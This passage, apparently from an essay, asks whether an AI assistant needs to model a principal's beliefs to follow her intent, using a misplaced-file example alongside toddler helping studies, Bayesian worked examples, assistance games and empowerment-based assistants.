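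Butterfill suggests a way round the problem for people who can act together. A new parent is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus. A stranger grabs the front wheels, makes eye contact, raises her eyebrows and smiles. The parent can reason as follows:

1. You are about to attempt some joint action or other with me.
2. I am not about to change the single goal of my actions.
3. Therefore, a goal of your actions will be my goal.

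The parent does not have to work out what the stranger is thinking, or even understand each of her movements. If she tips the pram in a way that looks wrong to him, he still has some reason to think she is trying to get it onto the bus. Similarly, if Ayesha wants the cat and you signal that you will help her, she can conclude that you are reaching for the cat, even though she is wrong about what you believe.

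The inference is not deductive, and it depends on background conditions. The helper must have mostly true beliefs about what the other person is trying to do and be willing to do it, and there should be no obvious rival goal. Someone patiently chopping a large pile of carrots in a tidy kitchen can rely on a helper to have understood, but someone surrounded by half-prepared ingredients has less reason to. Butterfill accepts that the inference does not remove the problem of false belief. You now need to know what Ayesha wants, although she no longer needs to know what you believe.

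### Applying the inference to delegation

The parent with the pram is in Ana's position, since he starts with a goal, and the stranger is in the agent's. Because the agent is working with her, Ana can infer that its goal is to get the contract to the client, without having to understand the agent. Her conclusion will be true only if the agent has identified her goal correctly.

If the agent runs the inference itself, the result depends on where its own goal came from. Suppose it read Ana's words as an instruction to send the client the draft and adopted that goal. It then reasons that because Ana is acting with it and its own goal is fixed, she must want the client to have the draft. This adds no evidence about what Ana wants, because the agent's goal already rests on its reading of her instruction.

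The inference is more reliable if the goal was settled beforehand, as when Ana told the agent that morning to get the contract to the client. The agent can then conclude that her instruction is meant to serve the goal they are already pursuing. But if the client has since asked to see the draft, and Ana knows about the swap, she may mean exactly what she says, and an agent that holds its goal fixed would override her. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know whether her goal has changed, which it can't learn from her words because they are the same in both.

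Ana's instruction counts as a contribution to a shared goal, even though only the agent touches the files. Butterfill requires a goal to which each party's actions are directed and in which they can all succeed together, and her instruction is directed to such a goal. But she may do nothing else. The parent can watch the stranger lift the pram and adjust his own grip, and they can both see where it is going. If Ana closes her laptop after giving the instruction, she can't correct the agent, and it can't learn more from her later behaviour about what she wanted.

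The stranger at the bus stop offered to help, but nobody asked the agent whether it would. This missing agreement may not affect what Ana can know. Butterfill allows people to rely on a widespread disposition to help, as a child struggling with a coat can rely on the family around her, and a disposition that comes from training could be just as predictable. But Ana would need to know what kind of disposition it was. If training has made the agent reliable at carrying out the wording of requests, she can predict that it will act on her words, but not that it will share her goal. A convention that people and agents learn by training together might give both sides better signals.

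Agreement matters more on accounts that include commitment. Tomasello regards a joint commitment as essential to collaboration, and it is doubtful that an agent that never agreed to anything has made one. Butterfill's shared goals don't require commitment, but he says a lack of freedom can undermine them. In his example, Hendrik and Arch have been told to tidy away some toys, and Hendrik threatens Arch to make him do all the work. All four conditions may hold, but Hendrik's control, rather than the shared goal, explains what Arch does. If an agent does whatever it is instructed to do simply because it was instructed, the instruction controls it in much the way that Hendrik controls Arch. The comparison is imperfect, because a trained agent faces no threat and may have no contrary wish for training to suppress.

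### Toddlers who help

An experiment published by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in 2006 provides the best-known evidence that helping starts early. They tested 24 children aged 18 months with an adult who ran into ten different problems. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In another, his hands were full of magazines and he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet. Each task had a control version in which he did not need help, for instance because he had thrown the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks children helped significantly more often than in the control version. They usually helped within seconds, before he had asked.

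These children could tell an accident from a deliberate throw, so they were sensitive to what the adult was trying to do. But the adult had no false beliefs that mattered. His reaching showed his goal, and a child who knew the goal and could see the peg had all the information she needed to help. The experiment supports the view that a helper can help without modelling the principal's beliefs when the goal is plain and the principal is not mistaken.

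In 2009, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello made the task depend on belief. An adult saw a toy go into one of two boxes. Another adult then moved it to the other box and locked both, either while the first adult was out of the room or while he watched. The first adult then tried to open the box that was now empty. If he had missed the move, he probably wanted the toy, so the helpful response was to fetch it from the other box. If he had seen the move, he presumably wanted the empty box for some other reason, so the helpful response was to open that one. His actions at the box were the same in both conditions, but the researchers reported that 18-month-olds responded differently depending on what he had seen, while results for 16-month-olds pointed the same way but were less clear.

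This task is a simple version of the folder case, so it would be important if toddlers could reliably pass it. Later attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. In 2018 Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois reported that they had failed to replicate it with 18-month-olds. The finding therefore supports early belief attribution much less strongly than it seemed to in 2009.

Even if the result holds, the children may not be thinking about beliefs. Beate Priewasser and colleagues proposed in 2018 that children reason teleologically, meaning that they work out what the adult has reason to do from the facts as they see them, not from what he believes. When the adult returns to find a toy that interested him locked away, he has an obvious reason to get it out, so the child fetches it. When he has watched somebody else move the toy and then tries the other box, the toy no longer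 explains his behaviour, so the child looks for a reason to open that box. On this account, the child needs to remember what happened while the adult was in the room but does not need to represent a mistaken belief.

A teleological assistant would do well in the folder case if it could tell from Ana's morning message what she had reason to do. It would have trouble if the facts gave her reason to send either document and the assistant could only tell from her beliefs which one she meant. If the client could use both the contract and the draft, for example, the assistant would have to know whether Ana had heard about the swap.

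### Why the evidence does not transfer to machines

If the teleological reading is right, toddlers really help others without attributing beliefs to them, which counts against the claim that helping requires attributing beliefs. A learned agent may still be unable to help in the same way, because toddlers rely on things that the agent may lack.

One of them is similarity. In Butterfill's account of how people read goals from actions, an observer does not need explicit knowledge of what others notice or find desirable, because she may rely on being similar enough to them. A toddler and an adult in the same room see the same peg, have similar bodies, and find it natural to pick up something that has been dropped. A language model's sense of what is worth doing comes from its training data and feedback. It may match Ana's closely, but somebody has to check that before relying on it.

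Toddlers in these experiments also respond to actions, while an assistant usually has to respond to words. Butterfill discusses an experiment by Brian Hare and Tomasello in which chimpanzees looked for food in one of two containers. The chimpanzees succeeded when they saw another chimpanzee, or a person, reach for the right container and fail to get it, but not reliably when a person helpfully pointed to it. A reach shows its goal directly, but pointing works only if the audience recognises what the pointing is for.

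Butterfill suggests that joint action could help a learner bridge this gap. If she assumes that the person pointing is working with her, she can use the "your goal is my goal" inference to treat the gesture as an attempt to get the food. She will then look in the right place without understanding communication. In an experiment by Susan Leekam and colleagues, an adult showed children a replica of the container that held a reward, and three-year-olds chose correctly more often when the adult's expression was engaging than when it was neutral. The children may have understood what the adult wanted to tell them, or they may have thought she was looking for the reward with them.

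Either way, the adult was indicating the right container. A learner who mistakes pointing for a kind of reaching will still find the food as long as the person pointing knows where it is, but Ana is pointing at the wrong folder.

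## The argument that following intent requires a belief model

An agent that treats Ana's instruction as pointing to her goal will go wrong whenever she points at the wrong folder. It is tempting to conclude that no agent can follow her intent unless it models what she believes. The argument has four steps:

1. An instruction does not by itself settle what the principal wants.
2. What a principal says depends on her goal and her beliefs together.
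3. An agent that works back from the instruction to the goal therefore has to allow for the beliefs.
4. So an agent that follows intent must model the principal's beliefs.

Researchers who build assistants often accept something close to this conclusion. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) reports a growing consensus that AI agents should build and maintain models of their human teammates. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) states that agents cooperating on a task usually need to track each other's mental states.

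Step 1 is easy to grant. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, a person in a maze of locked doors asks a robot for a red key, and there are three. The robot can work out which one to fetch by considering which gem the person seems to be after. This requires a goal model, but nobody in the maze is wrong about anything, so the robot has no reason to have a belief model here.

Step 2 applies to some instructions more than others. If Ana had written "send the client the contract", she would have used the same words whichever folder she thought it was in. "Send the file in folder A" describes a step towards her goal, and she chose that step based on where she thought the contract was. Principals give many instructions like the second, because naming a file, a button or a person is quicker than explaining a purpose.

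Step 3 follows from the rules of probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal}, \text{belief} \mid \text{instruction}) \propto P(\text{instruction} \mid \text{goal}, \text{belief})\; P(\text{goal}, \text{belief})$$

The left side is the probability of each combination of goal and belief once the agent has heard the instruction. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would say those words. The second is the probability of the combination before the instruction, given everything else the agent has seen, such as the log. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. To find the probability of a goal, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

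### The folder case in numbers

Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that Ana wants the client to have the contract and 10% confident that she wants them to have the draft. Based on the log, it estimates a 95% chance that she doesn't know about the swap. Ana also accidentally names the folder she didn't mean 5% of the time. She then asks for "the file in folder A", which now holds the draft.

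| Ana wants | Ana is | Probability beforehand | Chance she says "folder A" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | unaware of the swap | 0.855 | 0.95 | 98.6% |
| Contract | aware of it | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Draft | unaware of the swap | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Draft | aware of it | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.6% |

The two contract rows add up to about 99%. Ana would say "folder A" 95% of the time whether she wants the contract and missed the swap or wants the draft and knows about it. The agent can therefore tell these two cases apart only by using what it knew before she spoke.

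A goal-only agent uses the same rule but assumes that Ana knows what is in each folder. On that assumption, she would ask for folder A by mistake if she wanted the contract and on purpose if she wanted the draft:

$$P(\text{contract} \mid \text{"folder A"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The goal-only agent began 90% confident of the right answer, and her instruction has reduced that to 32%.

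The gap is wider if both agents start with no idea which file she wants (a prior of 0.5). The goal-only agent then gives the contract a 5% probability, which makes it 95% sure of the wrong file, while the belief-modelling agent gives the contract 90.5%.

### When each agent asks

Suppose sending the right file is worth +10, sending the wrong one −10, and asking Ana first +8, assuming she then gives the right answer. If an agent thinks its preferred file has a probability *p* of being the right one, its expected value from sending that file is 20*p* − 10. This is more than 8 only if *p* is above 0.9, so an agent that is less than 90% sure should ask.

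| Prior for the contract | Agent | Probability it gives the contract | What it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | goal-only | 32% | asks | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | belief-modelling | 99% | sends the contract | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | goal-only | 5% | sends the draft | −8.1 |
| 0.5 | belief-modelling | 90.5% | sends the contract | 8.1 |

The payoffs in the last column use the belief-modelling agent's probabilities, which are correct if the assumptions about Ana are correct. With a prior of 0.9, the goal-only agent does little harm because Ana's words conflict with what it expected her to want, so it becomes unsure and asks. The belief model is then worth only 1.8 points. With a prior of 0.5, her words don't conflict with the goal-only agent's expectations, so it expects to earn 9 points, does not ask, and loses 8.1 points on average.

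The same payoffs determine how strong the evidence of Ana's mistake must be before an agent should depart from her words. With a prior of 0.5, the belief-modelling agent should send the contract without asking if the chance that she is unaware of the swap is above about 94%, send the draft without asking if it is below about 6%, and ask in between. The 95% in the example is just above the upper threshold. With a prior of 0.9, the agent should send the contract if she is more likely than not to be unaware. Otherwise it should ask, even if it is certain that she knows about the swap, because it then has the same doubts as the goal-only agent.

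### Assistance games

The goal-only agent is more than a straw man, because the best-known formal model of assistance makes the same assumption about the principal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A^H* and *A^R* are the actions open to each player, and *T* gives the probability of the next state after both have acted. The parameter *θ*, drawn from the set *Θ*, describes what the human wants, and the reward function *R* depends on it. *P₀* gives the probabilities of the starting state and of *θ*, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human observes *θ*. At every step, both see the current state and each other's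 actions. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a human who only does the task well is not, in general, the best teacher. In their navigation example, the expert route leads to the point of highest reward, and the robot learns little from it about anywhere else. The robot learns more from a route chosen to instruct it, which passes through both high-reward points.

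The robot is uncertain only about *θ*. In the folder case, the folders' contents are part of the state, so the game assumes that Ana can see them. If Ana wanted the contract, she would ask for folder B unless she misspoke, so a robot that hears "folder A" should reason as the goal-only agent does. The game models Ana's goal but does not allow her to have a false belief about the world.

This assumption makes the mathematics much easier. Because *θ* is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for *θ*. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement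 Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues use the same property, which they describe as the human being a "full information agent", to reduce the problem's complexity by an exponential factor. Their method also allows the human to be less than perfectly rational, but this doesn't cover Ana, who acts rationally on a false belief about the world.

Shah and colleagues published a definition in 2020 that allows either player to see only part of the state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) derives some of the consequences. In this version, each player receives private observations, and the human chooses her actions based on the history of what she has observed and done. This game fits Ana's situation better, since she saw the folders in the morning but did not see the swap.

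Even here, she can be mistaken only in a limited way. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 98% likely happen 98% of the time. If coworkers swap the files one day in 50, a calibrated Ana would be 98% sure that the contract was still in folder A, and she would be wrong today only because they happened to swap the files. Real principals are often more certain than that, and some have never considered that anyone might move their files.

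An assistant in this game has to consider what its actions will let the human see. Even an assistant that fully shares the human's goal must sometimes take an action that leaves the human with less information than an equivalent alternative would. One reason is that its choice of what to obscure can signal something more important that only the assistant knows. Finding the best pair of strategies is also far harder than in the basic game.

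### Working back from instructions to goals

CLIPS, a system built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, applies Bayes' rule to ordinary language. It assumes that the human makes a plan for both parties, does her own part and sometimes asks for help with the robot's. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan and selects its important actions, such as picking up a key. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express those actions in the words the robot heard. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities by the probability of the human's movements under the same plan to get an updated probability for each goal. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

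CLIPS deliberately ignores the robot's own behaviour when inferring the human's goal, because an assistant that counted its own idleness as part of the joint plan could conclude that the human must have a goal she needs no help with.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household ones. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The right answer is three of each. These are the results for the mazes:

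| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Most efficient literal reading | not applicable | 0.65 |

GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. The gap between CLIPS and the literal reading is more informative, because both use a language model to interpret the words but only CLIPS infers what the person is trying to achieve. In both settings, the other methods that produced complete plans took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as CLIPS to reach the goal.

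All of this is inference about goals. CLIPS computes the human's plan from the true state of the maze, so it could not interpret a request for a key that someone had moved without her knowledge. The reason is clearer in an earlier model. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) treat the principal and assistant as a single mind with one goal and one plan, to avoid reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks. They acknowledge that this is peculiar, since a single mind would have no reason to tell itself the plan. The model's predictions still have a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgements about the team's goal, and the instruction raises the initial probability it gives to the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64. But the model can't represent a principal who is wrong about a file that the assistant can see, because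 it treats them as one mind.

Bayesian Delegation, an algorithm for teams of simulated cooks, goes without belief models too, although its authors describe it as theory of mind. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Too many cooks*, let each cook infer which job the others are doing, such as chopping a tomato or fetching a plate, so that it can take on a different job or help with the same one. Its rule is

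$$P(ta \mid H_{0:T}) \propto P(ta) \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, ta)$$

where *ta* is a possible allocation of jobs to cooks, *H* is the history, and *a* and *s* are the cooks' actions and the state of the kitchen at each step. An action counts as evidence for a job if it is a good way of getting that job done. In the experiments, pairs of these cooks finished in 35.3 steps on average. Cooks that began with the same expectations but did not update them from each other's behaviour took 37.6, and cooks that ignored each other's jobs took 71.1. With three cooks, the first two figures were 34.5 and 41.3. Every cook sees the whole kitchen, so the only hidden facts are intentions, and inferring those is enough.

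Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied assistance games at a much larger scale. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possible houses. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly from rewards. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

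Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains one network to choose the assistant's actions and to predict both the house the human wants and the human's next action. It uses these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real people, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When the AssistanceZero assistant built walls too high and the participant broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This assistant has a goal model, but again it needs no belief model, because the simulated human in its training chooses actions based on the goal and the true state of the building.

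A recent result shows how much an agent can learn from a principal who chooses her signals well. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot finishing a shape that begins as two stacked blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if she were alone, reasons that she would certainly do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one. If it gave the wide shape a probability *b* beforehand, it now gives it

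$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For any *b* below a third, this is less than a half, so the robot puts its block on top and spoils the shape. The human cannot prevent this, because putting her own block on top would suggest the tall shape even more strongly.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the human chose her action with the robot's inference in mind. If she had wanted the tall shape, her best move would have been to put her block on top, because even a literal robot would then have been certain of her goal. When she puts the block at the side instead, the pragmatic robot infers that she wants the wide shape. As its estimate of her rationality rises, its confidence approaches certainty. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the human's reward. They call the pragmatic robot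 corrigible because, in such games, she can steer it to any goal, regardless of what it initially expected.

The proof assumes that the human sees the state of the world. In Ana's case, the same reasoning makes matters worse. The two folders let her signal either file distinctly and without effort, so a pragmatic robot that thought she knew their contents would become certain that she wanted the draft. The goal-only agent shows the same effect. If it assumes that she slips only 1% of the time instead of 5%, then even with a prior of 0.9 for the contract it becomes 92% sure that she wants the draft and sends it without asking. Lazarski and Fisac answer worries about inaccurate models of the human by saying that pragmatic robots are more responsive to human cues however accurate the model is, but that helps only if the cue indicates what the human wants.

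An agent that uses Bayesian inference can include beliefs in its model, as the observers of the food-truck walkers did. Soares and colleagues built a model for a situation much like Ana's. Teams of three people searched a simulated collapsed building and left numbered markers to tell each other which rooms contained victims. The researchers secretly gave one member of each team a legend with the meanings of two markers swapped. The model used what each player saw and which markers they placed to infer who had the odd legend, and it did so significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers. But its designers had included a variable for each player's legend and specified that exactly one player had the odd one. The model also only observed the teams and did not help them.

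These systems support steps 1 to 3. Agents that infer goals do better than agents that follow instructions literally, and an agent can infer people's mistakes from evidence. Step 4 is a stronger claim, because it concerns what every successful agent must contain.

### A policy with no belief variable

Ana's agent receives a history, *h*, made up of the log, the contents of the folders and her instruction. An ideal belief-modelling agent chooses its action, *a*, as follows:

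$$\pi(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_{g,b} P(g,b \mid h)\, U(a,g)$$

Here *g* is a possible goal, *b* a possible belief, and *U* the payoff of the action if that is her goal. The belief appears on the right side of the equation, but the result is simply an action for each history. An engineer could work out that action for every possible history, store the answers in a table and delete the calculation. With the prior of 0.5, part of the table would read as follows:

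| History | Action |
|---|---|
| Files swapped, Ana away, no message to her, she says "folder A" | Send the contract |
| Files swapped, Ana away, colleague texts her, she says "folder A" | Send the draft |
| Files not swapped, she says "folder A" | Send the contract |

The table agent does exactly what the belief-modelling agent does, so it earns the same payoff, but it has no variable for what Ana believes.

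This point holds beyond the folder case. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is the same as solving a POMDP. The assistant's policy there maps its history to actions. Emmons and colleagues define it the same way in their richer games, even though the human in those games can lack information. Therefore, for any policy that uses a belief variable, there is another that performs just as well without one.

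A fixed principal can still learn, change her mind, answer questions and respond to what the agent does, provided that her responses depend on what happens between them and not on how the agent works inside. If the agent doesn't know which kind of principal it has, the table can hold the best action given the mix of principals it might meet. The table can also hold the answer if she asks, "Where did you think I thought the contract was?"

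The proof about optimal strategies in assistance games shows that a robot's probabilities for *θ* are enough for it to behave optimally, but not that every optimal robot has to store them. Even a robot that did store them would not thereby represent anything the human believes, because they are the robot's own probabilities about the human's goal.

AssistanceZero is a partial example of this in a trained system. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off planning after training and let the network choose each action directly from the history, the assistant did just as well without having to use its predictions of the house. The comparison with the table is imperfect because the same network had learned to make those predictions and may still have used information about the goal internally.

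The argument does establish that a successful agent must be sensitive to the principal's beliefs. Its actions must differ between some histories that differ only in what she has learned, as in the first two rows of the table. Suppose that the prior is 0.5, that the files have always been swapped, and that the colleague texts Ana about it half the time. An agent that responds to the text scores about 8.6 points per instruction. An agent that treats both histories alike does best by asking every time, which scores 8. If it cannot ask, its best score is about 0.5. Insensitivity therefore lowers the score substantially mainly when the agent has no way to check that carries only a small penalty.

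The mistake in step 4 is to treat this sensitivity as representation. The argument shows how the agent's actions must vary with the evidence, but not what inside the agent makes them vary.

### What is left of "requires" in new situations

Nobody could build the full table for a real office. If a log has twenty entries and each can be one of ten kinds, there are 10^20 possible logs. An agent sees only a tiny fraction of them in training, so a table filled in from experience would omit the rest. It would also have no entry for the green sticker on the office door, whose meaning everyone in Ana's office knows.

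Appealing to new situations does not make step 4 logically valid. If Ana would behave in some definite way after seeing the sticker, some action is still best for that history, and some policy without a belief variable takes it. But it is unclear how anyone would find that policy without first working out what she would believe. PPO had a similar problem in Minecraft, though with goals rather than beliefs. A policy that maps histories directly to helpful actions exists, since AssistanceZero's network can act that way, but PPO did not find one.

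The argument therefore supports a weaker claim about agents of limited size and experience. To handle a large and open-ended range of ways in which Ana might learn something, such an agent needs a compact way to treat them alike, and a single record of what she thinks takes far fewer links than a collection of cue rules. This makes a belief model a good engineering choice, and perhaps the only practical one for an agent that must act alone in unfamiliar situations. It does not prove that a trained agent will have one. Theorems about the world models that agents must learn bear on that question, but they need their own assumptions.

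A defender of step 4 could reply that any mechanism that handles every new route correctly should be called a belief model. That is reasonable for an agent that handles every route, but actual agents fail on some, so their success on any finite set of tests is compatible with either kind of mechanism.

### When information about beliefs is worth nothing

Even sensitivity is unnecessary in some conditions, the simplest being when the principal is right. If nobody has swapped the files, the goal-only agent and the belief-modelling agent assign the same probabilities and send the same document.

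Information about beliefs also loses its value if the agent knows the goal from another source. Suppose Ana's morning message makes the agent 99.9% sure that she wants the client to have the contract. When she then asks for folder A, the goal-only agent concludes that she probably made a slip, remains 98% sure that she wants the contract sent, and sends it. It is wrong about why she said "folder A", but the client gets the right file. With these payoffs, the goal-only agent sends the contract without asking only if it starts out more than about 99.4% sure of her goal.

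Making the same assumption about every principal can be enough too, as in a test where nobody ever knows about the swap. Tracking what Ana in particular knows helps only if principals differ in what they know and the agent has evidence of the difference. If its log does not show whether she was told, the agent can rely only on how common such mistakes are in general.

Finally, the same action may be best whatever Ana believes. If she wouldn't mind the client having both documents, the agent can send both. If asking were worth 9.9 points instead of 8, both the belief-modelling agent and the goal-only agent would ask, even when the belief-modelling agent was 99% sure. Its better estimate of what Ana believed would then add no points.

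## Ways of assisting without a belief model

The agents in the previous section inferred what the principal wanted and acted on it. Researchers have also built assistants that skip this inference, and others that learn to help through training without being told how to interpret people. None of these designs includes a variable for what the principal believes. The experiments rarely involve a principal who is wrong about the world, so most of what follows about Ana's case is reasoning from how each method works.

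### Empowerment

An assistant can help someone without knowing her goal by giving her more control over what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *AvE* with a robot that operates several doors. If the robot guesses which room a person wants, it may open the wrong door. To increase her options instead, it opens every door that gives her access to somewhere new, but not a door that is too small for her or one that leads to a room she can already reach.

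The measure of control is called empowerment. For a person in state *s*, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{a}\mid s)} I(\vec{A};\, S_T \mid s), \qquad I(\vec{A};\, S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}, s)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of her actions, *S_T* is the state *T* steps later, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information, *I*, is the amount by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about *S_T*. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if she can reliably reach any of four rooms, and 0 if she is locked in.

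Du and colleagues tested an assistant in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements, running over 100 trials in each condition.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
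| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

The percentages show how often the person reached the goal, and the step counts are averages over successful trials. Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress before time ran out.

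Calculating empowerment becomes impractical in larger environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum with the control that the human actually exerts given how she behaves:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

In this formula, *π_H* and *π_R* are the policies of the human and the robot, *a_t^H* is the human's action at time *t*, *s⁺* is a state at some random later time, and *γ* is the discount factor. Neural networks learn successor representations, which predict how likely each future state is, with and without knowledge of the human's latest action. The robot receives a reward when knowing the action changes the prediction a lot.

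With two blocks in the grid, the new method eventually did as well as AvE. With more blocks it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. The human was a program trained to imitate people. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen | Successor representations | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
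|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees the human a higher minimum reward. The proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over many goals, and the assistant may obstruct a particular goal that narrows her options. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel less freely.

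Empowerment has a further problem when the principal is mistaken. Suppose Ana is equally likely to name either folder. An agent that always sends the file in the folder she names gives her one bit of control over what the client receives. So does an agent that always sends the file in the other folder, because her words determine the outcome just as reliably. After the swap, only the second agent sends the file she wants, but both score equally because mutual information measures how much her choice affects the outcome, regardless of whether she gets the outcome she expected.

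In the games, this matters less because the human sees what her actions do and can adjust. Ana can't, because she sends one instruction and closes her laptop. Myers and colleagues assume that the human and the assistant observe the same state, and leave for future work the cases where the human sees less.

Empowerment would still protect her from some irreversible mistakes. If she says "delete the one in folder B" and that file is the only copy of the contract, deleting it would remove outcomes she could otherwise bring about, so the agent has a reason to keep it. But sending an email is irreversible too, and an agent that optimized only for her future options might never send it.

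### Empowerment for language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence on the program by typing it herself. The assistant should write that part and stop when she has a real decision to make.

To build the training data, the researchers took existing programs, cut each one at a random point and asked a language model how likely the continuation was. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfied

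$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

where *ℓ* is the text of the program, *n* is the point of the cut, *i* is the length of the continuation and *η* is a threshold. The language model saw only the code written so far and had no access to the problem the code was meant to solve.

In tests with a simulated programmer, the method's success rate with one 8-billion-parameter model was more than double that of the strongest alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the same model without the training. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and the assistants were small models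 that are now well behind the best.

This assistant uses a statistical model to predict what people type next, without trying to identify the programmer's goal. Its predictions can make a false belief more harmful. Suppose a programmer wrongly believes that a list is sorted and starts to write a binary search, which works only on sorted lists. The rest of the search is very predictable, so the assistant completes it.

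### Sharing the controls

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control the same device, such as a drone. Earlier systems usually needed a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements. Their agent, the copilot, treats the user's commands as one more sensor reading, alongside the state of the device, and learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Part of the reward is fixed in advance, such as a penalty for tilting, and the rest depends on whether the user's task succeeded.

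The copilot does not simply take the action it rates highest, because people steer badly if a machine keeps ignoring them. It considers every action *a* that satisfies

$$Q'(\tilde{s}, a) \ge (1-\alpha)\, Q'(\tilde{s}, a^*)$$

and picks the one closest to the user's command. Here *Q'* is the estimated value of an action above that of the worst one available, *s̃* combines the state with the user's input, and *a\** is the best action. If *α* is 0, the copilot takes over. If *α* is 1, it does whatever the user says.

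Reddy and colleagues tested a copilot in the game Lunar Lander, where it could not see the landing site. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully 15% of the time alone and 29% with the copilot, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The copilot alone landed successfully less than 3% of the time. Twelve human players also succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone.

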